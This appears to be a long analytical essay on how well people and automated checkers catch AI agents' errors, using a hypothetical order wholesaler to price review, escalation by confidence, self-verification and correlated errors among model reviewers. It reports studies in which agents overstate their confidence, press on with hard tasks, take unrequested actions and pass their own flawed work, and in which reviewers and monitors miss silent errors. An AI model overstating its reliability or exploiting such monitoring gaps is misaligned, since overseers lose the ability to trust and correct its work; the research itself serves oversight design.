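These experts had unusually good conditions, since they had watched each video and committed to a score before seeing the AI's. This seems to have protected their scores. After seeing a planted error, they changed their score only about a fifth of the time, and about one in six of those changes moved towards the wrong score. The study had no comparison group that saw the AI's score first, so the order may not be the reason. Teaching quality is also partly a matter of taste, and the experts' independent scores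 agreed only moderately, so some of the misses may be differences of opinion.

Detection rates in medicine are no better. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. They caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, with similar rates for omissions and objective errors. *One note in three* (2026) cites a company's study in which clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while the company's automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. If all the automated findings were correct, the clinicians noticed only about a quarter of the flawed notes. But the company was evaluating its own product, and some of the reviewer's findings may have been false alarms.

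### What a 39% catch rate is worth

Suppose half of the wholesaler's errors are visible and staff catch all of those. If clerks also read every update and find 39% of the silent errors, the overall detection rate rises from 0.5 to about 0.70. The agent then needs 98.4% accuracy instead of 99.0%, not counting the clerks' time.

That isn't enough for an agent that errs on 2% of updates. Errors would cost about $6.20 per update, down from $10.10 without the review but still more than the $5 the agent saves. To break even, the clerks would have to catch about 52% of the silent errors. The programmers came close to that rate in the second round, after seeing what they had missed, but fell far short in the first.

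### How people check when nobody is testing them

People in experiments know they are being watched. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, asking whether they check what AI tools give them. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they check at least sometimes, but only 13% said they always do. A quarter described comparing the output with other sources, such as a search engine.

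About 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they already know. Kelley and colleagues warn that this rule fails if the only errors are ones the user doesn't spot, as with silent errors. Some respondents said they used to check but stopped as they came to trust the tool. Because these are self-reports, 75% is probably an overestimate of how often people verify a particular answer.

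Professionals take shortcuts too. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. They rarely watched an agent while it worked and did most of their checking afterwards. The researchers identified four shortcuts:

- **Trusting the plan.** Developers agreed a plan with the agent and assumed that it had followed it. This misses any step the agent skipped or did differently.
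- **Trusting the tests.** If the code passed, they took it to be correct. All the silent defects in the programming study passed the supplied tests.
- **Skimming.** They glanced over the code, the agent's reasoning or its summary for anything odd, which works best on errors that look odd.
- **Trusting the agent on unfamiliar ground.** One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he or she hadn't known a month earlier, because every line "looked legit".

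Some developers were much stricter with important work. One read and approved every line of code that was part of a larger system, because colleagues would rely on the developer's understanding of it to make decisions. Others let agents "run wild" on prototypes, which is reasonable if nobody will depend on the result. The interviews were in mid-2025, and the developers mostly gave agents small tasks, so checking was probably easier than it would be for an agent that works alone for hours.

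### Why rare errors are easy to miss

Engineers had reason to expect this decades before AI agents. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating an industrial process can make problems with its human operators worse. A designer automates a job to remove human error, then leaves a person to watch the machine and step in when it fails. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) summarises her first irony, which is that the more advanced the control system, the more crucial the operator's contribution. Naito writes that the operator is left with the tasks that suit human cognition least, monitoring a system that usually works and intervening when it fails in an unfamiliar way.

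Operators also lose practice, because the machine does the routine work that taught them the job. In the survey by Shukla and colleagues, 12 of 21 experienced coding-agent users worried about losing their understanding of the code. Developers in the interviews found it harder to review code they hadn't written.

Research on aviation and other automated work has since described *automation complacency*, in which people monitor a system less closely when it has been reliable. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described examining the AI's work at first and becoming "mindless" once it was clearly doing a good job. Even highly motivated people can't stay vigilant for long periods, according to Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020).

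A separate problem, the *low-prevalence effect*, is that even people who are actively searching for something miss a larger share of cases when it is rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) gives the example of people checking images of blood cells for rare abnormal ones, who become more inclined to answer "normal" even when the cell is abnormal. A second reviewer may not help much, because people who see the same low rate tend to develop the same bias and miss the same cases.

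In the teaching experiment, about a quarter of the scores used to measure detection were wrong, and the experts' objections to scores were justified about three times in five. If a clerk with the same 44% catch rate and the same false alarm rate reviewed 1,000 order updates, 20 of them wrong, the clerk would flag about nine of the errors and 98 correct updates. Only about one flag in 12 would be justified. Most people would learn to trust their doubts less and raise fewer of them, and the catch rate would fall below 44%.

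Clearing up those false alarms would cost the wholesaler about $980, while catching the nine errors would save about $8,700. The firm should therefore want the clerk to keep flagging, even though the clerk would find that most of the flags were wrong.

The low-prevalence effect also makes the experimental figures look optimistic. A third of the tasks in the programming study had a silent defect, and another third had a visible one. Real agents can be much more accurate, and their reviewers may go weeks between errors. If catch rates fall as errors get rarer, reviewers will miss a larger share of a more accurate agent's errors. No study here compares the same reviewers on the same kind of agent output at different error rates, for example 30% and 1%, so the size of the effect on reviews of agent output is unknown.

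### Paying people to stay alert

A firm might try to solve the problem by rewarding accurate work. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that this gets more expensive as the AI improves, which they call the *human-AI contracting paradox*. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that modern AI tools tend to fail rarely but unpredictably, and that these failures can be expensive, so the firm still needs people to look for them.

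Suppose the AI is wrong with probability *p*, and a worker who checks its output catches an error with probability *q*. Checking costs the worker effort worth *c*, and the firm pays a bonus *b* for every result that turns out to be right. Checking improves the worker's chance of the bonus only when the AI has made an error and the worker catches it, so the bonus must satisfy

$$b\,p\,q \ge c, \quad\text{that is,}\quad b \ge \frac{c}{p\,q}$$

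*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the finished work, the cost of keeping people checking at all grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

Suppose a check costs the wholesaler $1 of a clerk's effort and catches 90% of errors. An uncaught error costs $990 more than a caught one.

| AI error rate | Value of the check to the firm | Bonus needed for each correct update |
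|---|---|---|
| 20% | $178.20 | $5.56 |
| 2% | $17.82 | $55.56 |
| 0.2% | $1.78 | $555.56 |

The check is worth more than the clerk's effort in every row. But at a 2% error rate, the bonus costs three times what the check is worth, because nearly all updates are correct and the firm would pay the bonus nearly every time.

A $55.56 fine for each missed error would give the clerk the same incentive at almost no cost to the firm, but few clerks would take the job. Both schemes also depend on somebody discovering the errors. If half the missed errors are never discovered, the bonus or the fine has to double.

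The paradox applies to pay that depends on final accuracy, but firms can reward other things. For example, the wholesaler could plant errors in a tenth of the updates and pay $11.11 for each one a clerk catches. This would compensate the clerk for the effort, cost the firm about $1 per update on average, and make errors no longer seem rare to the clerk. Pay doesn't prevent fatigue, so the clerk would still need breaks and a manageable number of updates.

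Effort also depends on what people believe about the AI. A clerk who thinks the agent never makes mistakes has no reason to check its work, whatever the bonus. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines how workers who misjudge an AI's ability decide how hard to work, and how their effort determines whether a more capable AI improves the combined result.

### What raised the catch rate

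Three things went with better error detection in the programming study, the first of which was expertise. Advanced programmers did better than beginners, and although those groups were tiny, the trend across all 36 participants was statistically significant (p = 0.041). Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so knowledge of the subject seems to be what counts. In the teaching study, all 12 experts accepted a biology video that put the copying of DNA in the wrong stage of cell division, and one admitted not knowing enough to judge. A firm should therefore choose reviewers who could have done the work themselves.

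The second is feedback. After seeing their first-round results, participants didn't check more often, but they checked better.

| Share of silent-defect tasks in which participants | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Did any checking beyond the supplied tests | 91.7% | 91.4% |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 50.0% | 62.9% |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 41.7% | 57.1% |
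| Recognised the defect | 30.6% | 54.3% |
| Fixed it | 27.8% | 51.4% |

The improvement in fixing defects held up after Dissanayake and colleagues allowed for differences between tasks (p = 0.009). Practice or suspicion may explain some of the improvement. One participant said that failing a task that had seemed fine "made me think there might be a trap". Reviewers at work rarely get this kind of feedback, because they don't hear about a silent error they approved until someone discovers it. The wholesaler could supply it by comparing a sample of approved updates with the customers' original orders and showing each clerk what they missed.

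The third is time. Participants who spent longer on a task were more likely to fix the defect, even after the researchers adjusted for the round and the task's position in the session. But extra time helps only if people look in the right place. Participants spent an average of 8.7 minutes on the task with the back-to-back classes and 6.1 minutes on the one with the refunds, but 11 of the 12 missed the defect in the classes.

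## Whether agents know when they are wrong

Reviewers who catch only 39% of silent errors would probably catch more if they knew where to look. An agent could direct them by escalating the results it doubts, but this works only if it doubts the results that are wrong. Recent agents have become better at estimating how often they are right overall, but many are still poor at telling which of their results are wrong.

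### Why escalation depends on discrimination

Rabanser and colleagues imagine a coding agent that reports possible bugs with a confidence score. Its users block any change flagged with more than 85% confidence, then discover that its 90% warnings are right only 55% of the time. The agent is poorly calibrated, but users can correct for this by checking a sample of past warnings and reading "90%" as 55%. Relabelling can't help them tell real bugs from false alarms if the agent gives every warning the same score.

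Correcting an agent's overconfidence works only if the agent is overconfident in the same way on every kind of case. If it exaggerates its confidence on only one kind, those cases move up the confidence ranking, which also worsens its discrimination between right and wrong answers.

The wholesaler's figures show how well an agent must tell its right updates from its wrong ones for escalation to work. Suppose the agent gets 51 of 1,000 updates wrong, and clerks can take the 250 it is least sure of. The table assumes that confidence scores for right and wrong updates follow two bell curves of equal width.

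| AUROC | Errors among the 250 handed over | Error rate on the other 750 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (chance) | 13 | 5.1% |
| 0.57 | 17 | 4.6% |
| 0.72 | 28 | 3.1% |
| 0.8 | 34 | 2.2% |
| 0.9 | 43 | 1.0% |

If checks catch 90% of errors, the wholesaler can tolerate an error rate of about 4.6%, so even weak discrimination is just about enough. If checks catch half, it can tolerate only about 1%, which requires an AUROC of around 0.9. So escalation needs better discrimination when errors are harder to notice. The earlier example, in which the agent could sort its updates into easy, middling and hard, implied an AUROC of about 0.83.

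### Confidence after a finished task

Rabanser and colleagues measured both properties for 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and May 2026. The models attempted two sets of tasks, five times each. The first set was GAIA, which has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The second was 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The researchers dropped the other 24 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them. After each run, the agent reviewed its full record and rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

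Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, and Anthropic's Claude models were generally the best calibrated. Discrimination improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it stagnated and got worse in some of the newest models. On GAIA, the agents became better at estimating their overall success rate but not at predicting which questions they would get wrong.

The team's online results include Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and matching pages for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

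| Model | Released | Accuracy | Average gap between confidence and accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 20.5% | 67 points | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 60.3% | 27 points | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 79.5% | 11 points | 0.72 |

The shrinking gap is less impressive than it looks. Rabanser and colleagues found severe overconfidence on τ-bench. If these three models were overconfident at every level, their average stated confidence was about 88%, 88% and 90%, so the gap shrank because accuracy rose while confidence hardly changed. An agent that always claimed to be 90% sure would show the same improvement as its accuracy rose.

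The AUROC column shows progress from a low base. Claude 3 Haiku's score of 0.41 means that it tended to be more confident when it was wrong than when it was right. GPT-5.5's score is also rough, because 26 tasks leave few failures to compare with the successes. Rabanser and colleagues are more pessimistic about the τ-bench results. They report that for most models, setting aside the least confident results improved accuracy no more than setting aside random ones, and that only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 had a modest ability to choose which results to set aside.

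On GAIA, most models had some ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones, though this ability wasn't improving. The top agent on Princeton's *GAIA* leaderboard has an AUROC of 0.80. With the same AUROC, the wholesaler's agent could keep 750 updates at an error rate of about 2.2%. That rate is low enough if checks catch 90% of errors, but far too high if they catch half.

Part of the measured weakness may come from faulty answer keys, because an agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the benchmark marks it wrong. Almost every agent scored higher on predictability on the 26 clean tasks in the τ-bench airline set than on the full set, with the largest gains in calibration.

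The Princeton team suggests in its *Key Findings* that discrimination has improved so little because developers haven't yet targeted it in training. If that is right, discrimination may improve quickly once they do, as honest reporting did at OpenAI. But developers keep their training methods private, so outsiders can't confirm this.

### When models choose whether to escalate

A confidence score is useful only if somebody acts on it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested whether models escalate sensibly when they make the decision themselves. They used two models from each of four families: Qwen, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral. The cases came from five large sets of recorded human decisions:

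- whether a guest cancelled a hotel booking
- whether a lender approved a loan
- whether readers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic
- which of two films a viewer rated higher
- whom a driverless car should save in an accident (reported separately, because it is an ethical dilemma and not typical work for an agent)

The model first made a prediction, then chose between acting on it and escalating the case to a person. The prompt usually included a hint about accuracy, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 had their loans approved. Models escalated less as the stated accuracy rose, and the researchers fitted a line to find the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time.

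| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

A figure over 100% means the fitted line never drops to half, so the model would hand over most cases even if its predictions were perfect. Neither size nor family predicted the threshold. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, but the larger GPT-5 model was far less cautious than the smaller GPT-5 model.

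The prompts in this test didn't mention what an error or a hand-over would cost, so no threshold here is wrong in itself, but each suits only some work. With the wholesaler's costs, GPT-5-mini's threshold is optimal only if checks catch 99.9% of errors, and GPT-5-nano's only if they catch about 95%. A firm that switched from one model to the other to save money could greatly change its rate of silent errors, even if it changed nothing else.

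DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the hint, so each model had to estimate its own accuracy. They inferred these estimates by comparing how often each model escalated with its behaviour at known accuracies. Models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66%). The inferred estimates averaged between 76% and 97%, while actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%.

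GPT-5-mini's self-estimate averaged 80%, close to its average accuracy of 78%, but these averages hid large errors in both directions. The model underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 points on loans and overestimated it by as much as 27 points on toxic comments. The individual gaps are less certain than the general pattern because the method is indirect. It assumes that a model responds to its own internal uncertainty the way it responds to a percentage in the prompt.

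### Teaching a model the rule

The researchers also tried to correct the behaviour. They told two models that a wrong action is four times as bad as an escalation, which makes acting the better choice only when the action is more than 75% likely to be right. They then counted how often the models made the better choice.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
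| Hint and cost of an error | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Hint and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Hint, cost and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

For Qwen, neither change alone had much effect, but together they raised the share of good decisions by almost 17 percentage points. Reasoning alone made Qwen more accurate but also less likely to escalate, and the two effects cancelled out. The runs with more reasoning used only 50 cases per condition, so differences of a few points mean little.

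Further training worked much better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained the smaller Qwen model on worked answers that took the accuracy from the prompt, multiplied the error rate by the cost of an error, and compared the result with the cost of escalating. The model then made the right choice at least 98.3% of the time on every set of cases, including the film ratings, which were not used in the training.

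The model learned arithmetic. When the researchers removed the hint, it made up an accuracy figure, typically between 75% and 85%, and calculated correctly from that. Its score fell to about 84%, and to between 48% and 68% when an error cost four times as much as an escalation. At extreme costs, the right choice is the same for almost any accuracy, so a made-up figure does little harm. This training corrects a model's poor handling of costs, but a firm still has to find out how accurate the model is on each kind of case.

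These were all one-step predictions with two possible answers, and a prediction counted as correct if it matched what people had done. An agent that changes records over 20 steps can go wrong in many more ways, and nobody attaches an accuracy figure to each order.

### Doubts that don't change behaviour

Models are even less responsive when they have to both state their confidence and decide whether to answer. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave ten models questions from three tests, ranging from school mathematics to the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam. A right answer earned one point and abstaining earned nothing. The prompt stated the penalty for a wrong answer, from 0.1 to 100 points. At 100, answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 99% sure.

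The models kept answering almost everything, whatever the penalty, and their stated confidence hardly changed. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to abstain made no real difference.

The researchers then used the optimal threshold to decide, from each model's stated confidence, when it should answer. They recalculated the scores, scaling them so that losses at different penalties were comparable. On Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more, this raised all ten models' scores. Gemini 3 Flash went from −0.52 to −0.17, and GPT-5-nano from −0.69 to almost zero. But none of the ten did better than a model that never answered, which would have scored zero.

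Wang and colleagues conclude that models often know they may be wrong and fail to act on it. I think that is only partly true for the hardest test, where the models' stated confidence was very inaccurate. GPT-4.1-mini's confidence was off by 84 points on average. GPT-5-nano gained the most from the rule, but its stated confidence averaged about 51%, so the rule probably improved its score mainly by making it decline nearly every question. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the rule again helped all ten models, and nine ended with positive scores.

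GPT-5-mini was tested in both experiments. It responded to costs when DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave it an accuracy figure and asked about escalation separately, but it barely responded when it had to judge its own accuracy and decide in a single reply. The tasks also differed, so the format may not fully explain the difference. A cautious firm would ask the agent for a confidence score and have ordinary software compare it with the threshold.

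### How much reading a confidence score saves

Ahuja measured how useful all this is to a reviewer, testing four models on six kinds of document work in three set-ups and running each of the 72 configurations three times. The first set-up was plain, the second required the model to cite sources and state its confidence, and the third added a step in which the model reread its work against the source and corrected it.

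Each configuration faced two standards. To pass the demonstration, it had to get everything right in one run on one case, as a tool might in front of a committee. The production standard had four requirements:

- at least 99% of items correct across all cases and repeats
- identical output when the same input is run again
- at least 95% of cited passages present in the source
- an AUROC of at least 0.70 for stated confidence

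Fifty-seven configurations passed the demonstration, and 32 of them met the production standard. Of the 25 that passed only the demonstration, 15 failed the confidence requirement, but all 15 also failed at least one other requirement. Ahuja set the four requirements from professional experience, so a different view of what a regulated firm needs would change the count of 32.

To estimate review burden, Ahuja assumed that a reviewer reads the least confident items first and wants at most 1% of items to be wrong and unread. Ahuja set the confidence cut-off for review using half the cases and tested it on the other half, as a firm would calibrate on a pilot and apply the result to new work.

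| Set-up | Share a person must read | Configurations that stayed within the 1% limit | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 20 of 20 | none stated |
| Cites sources and states confidence | 49% | 17 of 20 | 0.63 |
| Also checks its own work | 44% | 16 of 20 | 0.65 |

The plain set-up stays within the limit by construction, because the reviewer reads everything.

Self-checking broke the error limit in four configurations and the cheaper set-up in three, a difference too small to give much support to Ahuja's criticism of self-checking for breaking it. A better reason for suspicion is that a person read only 44% of items under self-checking, when a cut-off chosen with every error known would have required 47%. This suggests that some of the saving came from skipping errors. Self-checking also took 2.3 times as long as the plain set-up and brought no detectable gain in accuracy,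 though more of its citations were genuine.

Cutting review by half is surprisingly good for an AUROC of only 0.63. Under the bell-curve assumption, a person would need to read about two-thirds of the items in a single job with that AUROC and a 5.2% error rate. The average probably combines jobs such as copying fixed fields from a document, which every model did perfectly, with jobs where the reviewer can skip very little. On summaries of real company filings, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.52, so it was almost no help in finding errors.

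The calculation also appears to assume that a person who reads a wrong item always notices the error. If reviewers caught 39% of the errors they read, as the programmers did, 3.2% of items would still be wrong after the reviewers had read everything, more than three times the limit. A confidence score can direct reviewers to doubtful items, but they still have to spot the errors.

Ahuja ran this small study alone and is open about its weaknesses. One answer key was wrong, so two models lost marks for correct answers, while a third looked perfect because it made the same mistake as the key. None of the automated checks on the data caught the error, but Ahuja found it because the result looked implausible.

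### Other sources of confidence

A firm can also get a confidence score by asking the model whether its own answer is right. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested this with five small open models on multiple-choice questions. Each model picked an answer and was then asked whether that answer was true or false. The probability it gave to "true" served as its confidence. Phalod compared this with the probability the model had originally given the answer, adjusted for the answer's length.

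On difficult science questions, the self-check raised one Qwen model's AUROC from 0.56 to 0.89. On questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, the same model improved only from 0.59 to 0.67, and some other models got worse. TinyLlama fell from 0.56 to 0.36, which means it tended to give its wrong answers higher confidence than its right ones. A smaller Qwen model scored 0.55 or 0.62 depending on the wording of the question.

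This pattern fits the idea that rechecking catches slips but not mistaken beliefs. A model may notice a miscalculation on a second look, but it will probably approve a myth it learned as fact again. Phalod does not treat the two sets of questions as a clean test of this idea. If the idea holds for agents, self-checking is weakest for errors that come from misunderstanding the request, which also tend to get past rule-based checks.

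Without the adjustment for length, the original answer's probability was often a better guide than the self-check to whether the answer was right, and it requires no extra question. Firms that rent a model through a supplier's interface may not have that option, however. Rabanser and colleagues asked for a confidence score after each run because suppliers such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't generally give users these probabilities.

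Stated confidence scores also tend to bunch near the top of the scale. In Şenol's experiment with self-questioning, raising the confidence required to answer from 0.5 to 0.8 reduced the share of questions answered only from 94.5% to 93.7%. Raising it to 0.9 reduced the share to 87.6%. No threshold in that range would have sent a quarter of a firm's cases to its clerks.

### Stopping or asking partway through

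The easiest time for an agent to ask for help is before it changes a record, but these studies provide little evidence on whether agents can do this. Rabanser and colleagues asked for confidence only after the run was over, and the other studies used single questions, predictions or documents. Davidov and colleagues' work on stopping mathematics attempts that are likely to fail comes closest, but a trained add-on, not the model itself, estimated the chance of success.

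Asking the agent before it starts whether it will succeed isn't a full substitute. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents often succeeded on one attempt at a task and failed on another, even with the models' randomness turned down as far as the settings allowed. In those cases, the agent could not have predicted from the request alone that a particular attempt would fail.

There are also signs that agents press on when a task is hard. On GAIA's harder questions, Gemini and many Claude models took far more actions than on the easy ones, and both calibration and discrimination tended to be slightly worse. A firm can see an unusually long run without asking the agent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that signs like this, such as a change in how often the agent calls its tools, may predict failure better than the agent's own account, though they didn't test the idea. The wholesaler could pause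 any update that takes three times as many steps as usual and have a clerk check it before the agent saves anything. This check would miss an agent that quickly and confidently enters 24 bottles instead of 24 cases.

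## Whether automatic checkers catch what people miss

If an agent confidently enters 24 bottles instead of 24 cases, nobody has a reason to check that update, but an automatic checker can examine every update. Ordinary code does this well when it has a record to compare with. For other work, a firm could have a second language model read the result or have the agent test its own work.

Automatic checkers do find errors that people let through. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built one on GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 AI papers that had already passed peer review. They checked 316 of its flags by hand and confirmed 263 (83%). One paper reported a dataset of 30 million pairs when it had about 0.3 million. Most of the errors were minor, and the peer reviewers may have noticed some without mentioning them, but Bianchi and colleagues judged that 86 could affect the results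 or confuse a typical reader.

The same checker found only 60% of the 90 errors that researchers planted in five of their own papers. Whether that is good enough depends on whether someone else catches the other 40%.

### What a second checker adds

Suppose two checkers each catch 70% of an agent's errors. If their misses are independent, the second catches 70% of what the first lets through, and together they catch 91%. If they miss the same errors, they catch 70% together and the second is useless. Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. If each checker misses a share *m* of the errors, and *φ* is the correlation between their misses, then

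$$\text{share both miss} = m^2 + \varphi\, m(1-m)$$

With the wholesaler's costs, and ignoring what the checks themselves cost, the correlation matters a great deal.

| Correlation between the misses | Share of errors that at least one checker catches | Accuracy the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 91% | 95.0% |
| 0.4 | 83% | 97.3% |
| 1 (identical) | 70% | 98.4% |

An agent that errs on 4% of updates is worth using with the first pair of checkers but not with either of the others.

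If a checker finds 70% of silent errors and a clerk finds 39%, together they find about 82% if their misses are independent, but the clerk adds nothing if the checker already finds everything the clerk would. Similarly, if the agent misunderstood an order while entering it, a checker built on the same model may well misunderstand it too.

Engineers had the same problem with *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority output. If each program fails independently on one input in a thousand, two should fail together on only one in a million. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* by having students at two universities write 27 versions of a simple anti-missile program and running each on a million random inputs. Six versions never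 failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, but several versions failed on the same input far more often than independence predicts, including some inputs on which eight of the 27 failed.

Knight and Leveson had suspected that people working separately would make mistakes on the same difficult parts, such as boundary conditions. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, 11 of 12 programmers missed a boundary condition of this kind, back-to-back classes. Knight and Leveson also criticised testing two programs against each other and treating agreement as proof that both are right, because programs that share an error pass that test.

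Language models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were substantially more correlated between accurate models and between models from the same developer, so upgrading both an agent and its checker may make their errors overlap more. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine model judges, which made the panel worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

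Voting is a poor way to use several checkers, though. On the Colombian questions, at least one model was right 98.4% of the time, so on about 14% of the questions a model had the right answer but was outvoted. A firm looking for errors can instead investigate anything that even one checker flags, although it then has to deal with every checker's false alarms.

These studies had models answer the same questions, which is not quite the same as reviewing another model's work. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) notes that none of the research it surveys directly measured how often a reviewing model shares the blind spots of the model that did the work. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) comes fairly close to measuring this, using 900 review sessions on work with planted errors. Two fresh-context reviews together found 42.7% of the errors, while one of them combined with a different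 model's review found 56.7%. The comparison is retrospective, and the 56.7% comes from one of the better pairs available, so the true advantage is probably smaller.

### Agents that check their own work

An agent checking its own work should be the most likely checker to repeat its mistakes. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured how often this happens with ten agents on 89 command-line tasks. For each run, they found when the agent first had a complete solution, rebuilt the computer's state at that point and ran the benchmark's official grader on it. They then compared the grader's result with what the agent's own checks had shown.

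The agents checked their work in 99.5% of runs without being told to. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 92.7% of the time, but the checks caught only 61.4% of wrong solutions. The agents then fixed about half of the errors they had caught. Solutions that passed the agents' own checks were right only 51.5% of the time, compared with about 32% for first solutions overall.

Checks caught a smaller share of errors from stronger agents. The last column is each agent's error rate multiplied by the share of its errors that its checks missed.

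| Agent | First solutions that were wrong | Share of those that its checks exposed | Wrong and not exposed, as a share of all first solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88% | 70% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 75% | 63% | 28% |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 54% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51% | 58% | 21% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51% | 50% | 26% |

For all ten agents, the last figure is between 21% and 30%. The better agents made far fewer errors, but nearly all of the reduction was in errors that their checks would have caught anyway. This is a problem for people counting on better models to reduce the errors that checks miss.

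These figures cover only an agent's first round of checks, and the results are better by the end of the run. GPT-5.5 finished with 79% of the tasks solved. Its correct first solutions and its repairs of exposed errors account for only about 68%, so it must have fixed roughly another tenth later. That would leave about 15% of its runs with an error that its checks never exposed, compared with 27% for the smallest Qwen model. The labels are also imperfect, because language models decided where each solution was complete and what the checks showed. On 20 runs labelled by people, the three labelling models got everything right between 77% and 87% of the time.

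The 92.7% figure would not hold for easier work. Two-thirds of the first solutions in this study were wrong, so most alarms were bound to be genuine. If the order agent, which errs on 2% of updates, checked its work equally well, it would flag about 12 of the 20 errors in 1,000 updates and up to 96 correct updates. Only about one flag in nine would mark an actual error. The eight missed errors would cost an average of nearly $8 per update, more than the $5 the agent saves.

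Self-checking can improve with training. Luo and colleagues trained three small models on examples of a stronger model checking and repairing the small models' own solutions. The small models' success rates rose by 10 to 17 percentage points, partly because their first solutions got better.

### Verifiers that look at the screen

The model judges that Advani tested were bad at spotting false success, apparently because they relied on confident language. A verifier that examines evidence the agent didn't write could do better. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents one for agents that operate websites. The verifier writes its success criteria from the task before it has access to the run. It then picks the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and scores the run with and without them, to expose claims they don't support.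 A separate step checks for actions nobody requested, such as adding a product to the cart during a price comparison.

Rosset and colleagues measured agreement with human labels using *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Their verifier scored 0.64 on 140 runs labelled by their own experts and 0.58 on 106 runs labelled by contractors. Contractors judging the same runs scored between 0.53 and 0.57 against each other. The verifier passed 1% of the failed runs in the first set and 8% in the second, while two older verifiers passed between 22% and 60%.

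Some of these results may overstate the verifier's performance. The researchers refined the verifier on the first set, so 8% is the safer figure. The contractors also labelled each run before and after seeing the verifier's reasoning. Their individual agreement with the verifier was only 0.39 before, well below their agreement with each other, and rose to 0.63 after.

The contractors may have had good reason to change their minds. They revised 34 judgements about whether a task had succeeded, 31 of them from success to failure. In one run, an agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set all the right filters, and the annotator marked the run a success, but a cheaper car than the one it chose was visible in the results. The annotator described giving too much credit to work that looked methodical. This is the closest any of these studies comes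 to showing a checker catching an error that a person had just missed.

The verifier also rejects nearly a third of the runs that people consider successful. If it did the same with order updates and caught 92% of the errors, the wholesaler would pay about $1.78 per update for errors and $3.04 for false alarms, which cost $10 each. That would leave 18 cents of the $5 saving to pay for the verifier, which makes about 65 model calls for a typical web task.

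A stronger model doesn't solve this. When Rosset and colleagues upgraded one of the older verifiers from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, it mostly became stricter. The share of failed runs it passed in the first set fell from 45% to 10%, but the share of successful runs it rejected rose from 24% to 44%.

### Pooling several reviewers

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to frontier models and two commercial review tools. The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 of the errors, and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. Running the same model three times caught no additional errors, so the gain came from using different systems.

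If the systems had missed errors independently, fewer than one error in a thousand would have escaped all of them, but seven in a hundred did. Even so, the jump from 71 to 93 percent shows that they often miss different errors. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), an audit of two models as manuscript reviewers, concluded that they were unsuitable as scorers, screeners or figure checkers, but suggested that combining different models may work better than using either alone.

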